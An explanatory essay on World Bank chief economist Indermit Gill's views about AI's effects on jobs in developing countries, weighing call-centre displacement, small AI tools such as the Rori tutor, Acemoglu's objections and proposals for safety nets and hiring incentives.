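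This is compatible with research showing that AI assistance helps inexperienced customer-support staff the most. An assistant that makes a beginner nearly as productive as a veteran can make people with little training worth hiring, which would open office work to more of them, but it can also let a company handle the same calls with fewer beginners. Judging by the payroll data, the second effect seems to have been stronger in the United States. The balance could be different in a low-wage country, where a beginner costs much less.

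Losing these openings would hurt most where graduates already struggle to find work. The World Bank singles out parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where youth unemployment in some countries exceeds 25 to 30 percent and many of the unemployed are educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to become regional centres for exporting services. With 1.2 billion young people reaching working age across the developing world, other countries may have hoped to do the same.

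When a country loses a job that serves foreign clients, it also loses the foreign currency that job earned. Philippine exports of digitally delivered services grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to a World Bank case study covered in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). The country can use those dollars to pay for imported fuel and machinery. If a Philippine bank replaces a clerk with a chatbot, much of the saving stays in the country as profit or lower prices, but the Philippines loses export income when an American bank replaces a Philippine agent, and the saving stays in the United States.

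Losing call-centre jobs would do less harm if staff could move up into other office work, and better-paid white-collar jobs are still growing in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied. But of the call-centre workers there who change jobs, only 10.8 percent go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, which usually pay less and some of which are also exposed to AI.

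The danger varies by country. Kruse and Yu (2026), in research for the World Development Report, found that jobs linked to exports are least exposed in countries that specialise in farming or manufacturing, such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam. Ethiopia has few call-centre jobs now, but it could miss the chance to create them. Gill's warning about a route closing may therefore apply more to latecomers than to the Philippines, which has 1.68 million trained workers and long-standing clients. A country starting now would have to win its first contracts while competing with software for the simple calls on which new agents usually learn the job.

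## What does he want governments to do, and would it create enough work?

Gill wants developing countries to adapt existing AI tools to local conditions and spread them widely. He also wants them to improve conditions for business in ways he has recommended for years. Most of the benefits he describes are better public services and advice, such as better lessons, faster courts and timelier guidance for farmers. These could raise incomes, but he has said little about how many jobs they would create or how governments should help people who lose office work.

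### Adopt, adapt, advance

In his foreword to the World Development Report, Gill endorses a sequence proposed by Nayyar's team at the World Bank. A country adopts AI by using a finished product, adapts it by fitting it to local languages, laws and ways of working, and advances it by building leading models and the data centres that run them. Each step takes more money and skill than the one before. Gill wants adaptation to be the "mainstay", because imported tools often work badly in new surroundings and few countries can afford to compete in building leading models.

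The World Bank gives several examples of AI tools that worked less well in new settings. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Fixing such problems can be fairly cheap. A developer can connect a commercial chatbot to a ministry's own documents, or further train a publicly downloadable model on text in a local language.

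Gill thinks the most important recommendation may be to spread small AI widely instead of concentrating investment in a few firms with large models. Small AI means cheap tools for narrow tasks that people can use with basic phones, weak internet or little power. For example, the phone app Nuru works offline and, according to the World Bank, diagnosed a diseased leaf better than government farm advisers did. Another tool, Cough Against TB, correctly flagged nine in ten people in India when screening for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. A clinic would need to know how many healthy people the tool flags by mistake, since each of them needs a test.

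Gill would have governments use predictive AI in back offices before they use generative AI to serve citizens directly. Back-office tools do not require citizens to read well or have a good internet connection, and an official can check a forecast before acting on it. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which the World Bank says has made successful mediation more likely. In Bangladesh, however, a predictive system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did.

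This advice fits poorly with the rest of the foreword, where the main benefit Gill promises is expert knowledge by text message or voice call. Such services are front-line AI, and much of that AI is generative. The advice makes sense as a starting point for ministries with few technical staff, but a government that followed it strictly would postpone much of what makes him optimistic.

Gill also advises against trying to own every part of the AI supply chain. A country with its own data centre would still need foreign chips. He suggests buying from several countries and insisting that the systems work together, so that a government can replace one supplier without rebuilding everything. He points to India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, payment networks that let many banks and apps use the same system. AI components from different suppliers may be harder to combine. Nayyar's team warns that the components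 depend on each other and that suppliers from different countries can bring conflicting rules.

On regulation, Gill would start by encouraging industry to develop voluntary standards. Nayyar's team explains that regulators in developing countries have limited capacity and the technology changes quickly. Companies could agree to independent audits and safety tests without waiting for a new law. But they could also ignore the standards when compliance became expensive, so the team wants governments to use existing laws where markets fail to protect people.

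Gill thinks developing countries should leave the rich world to "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". He considers it more urgent for them to avoid arriving late to another technological revolution. Britain was about four times richer per person than India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. Gill does not assess how likely an AI catastrophe is. A poor country's finance ministry could do little alone to prevent one, but the country's citizens would suffer too, so it has reason to want some say in how the countries building AI manage the danger.

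### A mathematics tutor by text message

Gill's best example of adaptation is Rori, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. In a study by Henkel and colleagues (2024), which the World Bank cites, students used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week over eight months. They gained nearly a year of learning from roughly 35 hours of tutoring, at a cost of about $5 each.

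The result is impressive, but some of the gain could come from the extra hours of practice instead of the AI. The most useful comparison would be with students who spent the same time on printed exercises. The "year of learning" is also converted from test scores, and it may be a smaller gain than it sounds where students normally learn little in a year. The cost could rise if schools had to buy phones or pay staff to supervise the sessions.

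Rori also shows how much AI depends on other things, such as literacy. It tutors by text, so it is of little use to a child who cannot read, and the World Bank reports that 89 percent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text. Voice tools could help some of them, but schools would still need to teach reading.

### What has to be in place first?

Gill's recommendations on AI add to his older ones. In July 2026 he told OMFIF that young policymakers should not forget the fundamentals, by which he meant better conditions for small and medium-sized firms, cautious budgets, low inflation and growing openness to trade. He considers these necessary but not sufficient for development. Trade gives small economies access to foreign technology, but he said emerging economies impose twice as many barriers on each other as they face in rich countries.

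These policies may do more for employment than anything specific to AI. A tailor who uses a chatbot to find foreign customers will hire an assistant only if she can borrow money, get cloth through customs and rely on the electricity supply.

Paying for all this is harder. When Udaibir Das, OMFIF's vice chair, asked where the poorest countries would find the money to absorb AI, Gill did not name a source. He wants governments to borrow less freely, but AI requires spending on power lines, internet connections and good schools. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68 percent lacked consistent internet access, according to the World Bank. Small AI reduces the cost, but people still need electricity to charge their phones.

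Gill has acknowledged that AI could leave poor countries further behind. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* quotes his warning in the World Bank's June 2026 economic outlook that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap" if developing economies lack the right conditions. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. He raised the same risk in a February interview reported in Jiji Press' *World Bank Economist Seeks Cooperation from Japan on AI*. He hoped Japan would help spread the technology through trade and investment.

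Gill is more optimistic in his foreword about how far AI has already spread. He writes that one in five small firms across six developing economies uses AI chatbots, only modestly below the American share, which the World Bank puts at one in four. That is a fair claim about the firms surveyed, but all six countries are middle-income, and the survey left out the tiny businesses where most people in poorer countries work.

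The gap is much wider among the general public. According to the World Bank, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with about 5 or 6 percent in middle-income countries and below 1 percent in low-income ones. Gill notes that firms often use AI in shallow ways, mostly to search for information, write and translate. In the surveys mentioned earlier, American firms' lead was larger in AI agents and automated workflows.

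In the six countries, firms that didn't use AI most often cited lack of knowledge and high cost. Nayyar's team suggests advisers who match firms with suppliers, and online directories of AI products. Low-income countries have done the least planning for this kind of help, though they need it most. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by June 2026.

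### Better services or more jobs?

Rori employs hardly anyone, which is partly why it is cheap. If a human tutor cost $2,000 a year, the same money would pay for 400 students to use Rori. It need not take anyone's job, because it can reach children whom no tutor would ever have taught. Any other jobs it creates would come years later, if students who know more mathematics can find better work or start businesses.

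Gill would probably not regard this as a failure, and would count an app that saves a farmer's crop as a success even if it created no jobs. Opening the June conference at which Acemoglu spoke, he said the aim was productive jobs and the ultimate goal of economic activity was consumption. According to the transcript in the World Bank's *Daron Acemoglu on the Good-Jobs Imperative* (2026), Gill said poverty had fallen mostly because people earned more, not because more of them worked. He cited a 2017 paper that counted about 200 million unemployed people worldwide and 900 million who worked but were still poor.

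This is a good answer for the working poor, but it does not help young people who have no work. AI could create jobs for some of them by making accounting, marketing and serving foreign customers cheaper, which helps businesses expand. The firms that the World Bank surveyed expected AI to increase employment. But the biggest gains in China went to firms that were already highly productive, in regions with strong infrastructure and competitive markets. If the same happens elsewhere, hiring may rise least where jobs are scarcest.

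Making AI products also employs people. About half of the world's exports of goods used to build AI systems come from developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country. Some of the other work, such as labelling data, pays badly. In 2023, Kenyan gig workers who did this for leading AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2 an hour, barely above the minimum wage of about $1.20.

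A rough calculation suggests that faster growth alone would not create enough jobs. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to potential growth in developing economies. In the past, each point of output growth has come with 0.2 points of employment growth. At that ratio, employment would grow 0.16 points a year faster. With around 3 billion workers, that means about 5 million extra jobs a year, or 50 million over a decade. The Bank's economists expect 300 million young people to be outside work, education and training in 2035, six times that number. The ratio could be higher if AI mainly helped small firms grow, or lower if employers used it to avoid hiring.

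### Acemoglu's objection

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the conference's opening keynote two months before the World Development Report came out. He questioned the common assumption that workers benefit when AI makes them more productive at what they already do. If everyone can do more of the same work, the price of that work may fall.

Suppose an independent farm adviser visits ten farms a day for $3 each and earns $30. With AI she can visit 15. If other advisers do the same and the fee falls to $2, she still earns $30. If it falls to $1.50, she earns $22.50. In both cases farmers pay less for advice, but her income does not rise.

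Acemoglu criticised studies by the International Monetary Fund and the International Labour Organization for counting many such jobs as ones that AI would complement. The objection also applies to Gill's claim that AI would enhance one in six jobs, because the World Bank uses exposure scores from Gmyrek, who works at the International Labour Organization. However, the fee might not fall so far if many farmers who could never afford advice start paying for it. If Gill is right that expertise is scarce in poorer countries, this is more likely there than in rich ones.

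Acemoglu thinks workers gain more reliably when technology gives them new tasks. He also sees a large benefit for developing countries when it lets lower-paid workers do what only specialists could do before, as when a nurse takes on part of a doctor's work. He and Gill largely agree on this point but disagree about whether it will happen. Acemoglu said AI companies were making no effort to complement workers in developing countries. That is too strong, given tools such as Nuru, though these are a tiny effort compared with the industry's spending on automation.

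He described four possible futures for a developing country, depending on its digital infrastructure and on how the leading developers design AI:

| Digital infrastructure | AI mainly automates work | AI mainly creates new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Moderate productivity growth, few new jobs, harm to equality and the poor | High productivity growth and many new jobs |
| Inadequate | Little productivity growth, similar harm through changes in trade | Few or no benefits |

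Gill's recommendations mainly help a country improve its infrastructure and use of AI. They do much less to change what companies in the United States and China build. According to the World Bank transcript, Acemoglu gave the example of Mexico, where small manufacturers of car parts lost work after American companies introduced robots. A country can therefore follow all of Gill's advice and still lose jobs. Adapting AI to local needs gives the country some control, since a local developer can use a general model to build a tool for nurses, but it cannot make foreign customers keep buying the country's labour.

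The two economists also draw different lessons from the Industrial Revolution. Gill emphasises the countries that missed it, while Acemoglu points out that British wages stopped growing for about 80 years and that handloom weavers lost about two-thirds of their real wages. A country can grow rich from a technology long before most of its workers benefit, so both can be right, but people who reach working age by 2035 cannot wait that long.

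### Help for people who lose work

Gill does not mention unemployment support or retraining in his foreword or in the OMFIF interview, where he said only that there was still much to debate in social policy. Nayyar's team includes a short section in the World Bank report on improving safety nets as AI changes work. The team finds that social insurance coverage in developing countries is generally low, and that employers or the learners themselves pay for most mid-career training. A call-centre worker who has lost her job no longer has an employer to pay for her training. Yet the team's summary table of recommendations for governments includes skills, infrastructure and taxes but no income support.

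Gill advises governments not to use taxes that make software cheaper than workers. In the United States, businesses pay less than 5 percent in tax on automation equipment or software, while the average rate on labour has been 25 percent over the past four decades. Developing countries would be wise not to copy this, but following the advice would have less effect where most people work for themselves and pay no payroll tax.

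Safety nets also have limits. Acemoglu argued that income is more equal in Europe than in the United States mainly because Europe's lowest-paid jobs pay better, not because its governments redistribute more. On that view, safety nets can protect displaced workers from poverty but cannot make up for a lack of good jobs.

The Bank returned to the subject on 12 October 2026, after Gill had retired, with a panel at its annual meetings in Bangkok. The World Bank's event notice, *Small AI, Big Jobs* (2026), presented small AI as a tool for creating jobs. According to China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026), Banga argued there that developing countries might have more to fear from adopting AI slowly, and so missing out on new jobs, than from losing existing ones. ThaiPublica's *“Small AI” เปิดโอกาสประเทศกำลังพัฒนา* (2026) reported that he called job losses from large language models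 possible but unproven. That is reasonable for employment as a whole, but the Bank's own economists had already found fewer openings for office workers in South Asia.

Georgieva was more worried. She said AI was reducing demand for the routine work through which graduates usually gain experience, and she urged governments to put more emphasis on lifelong learning. She also wanted them to find sources of revenue that would hold up if fewer people worked and more income went to owners of capital. This matters for safety nets because a government may collect less tax from wages just as more people need help.

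Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's president, warned that growth does not guarantee new or good jobs. He wanted governments to give companies incentives to hire new graduates, so that long unemployment would not erode their skills and confidence. Gill had told OMFIF that wage subsidies and similar incentives often go wrong, partly because they waste money, though he thought South Korea had used them well. If a government subsidised 100 graduate jobs and companies would have filled 70 of them anyway, each extra job would cost more than three times the subsidy. That might still be worth paying if a first job prevented years of unemployment.

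Tharman also called for more work-study programmes and internships (Tham, 2026, *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads*). These may cost a government less than wage subsidies, but they depend on employers still having junior work to give.
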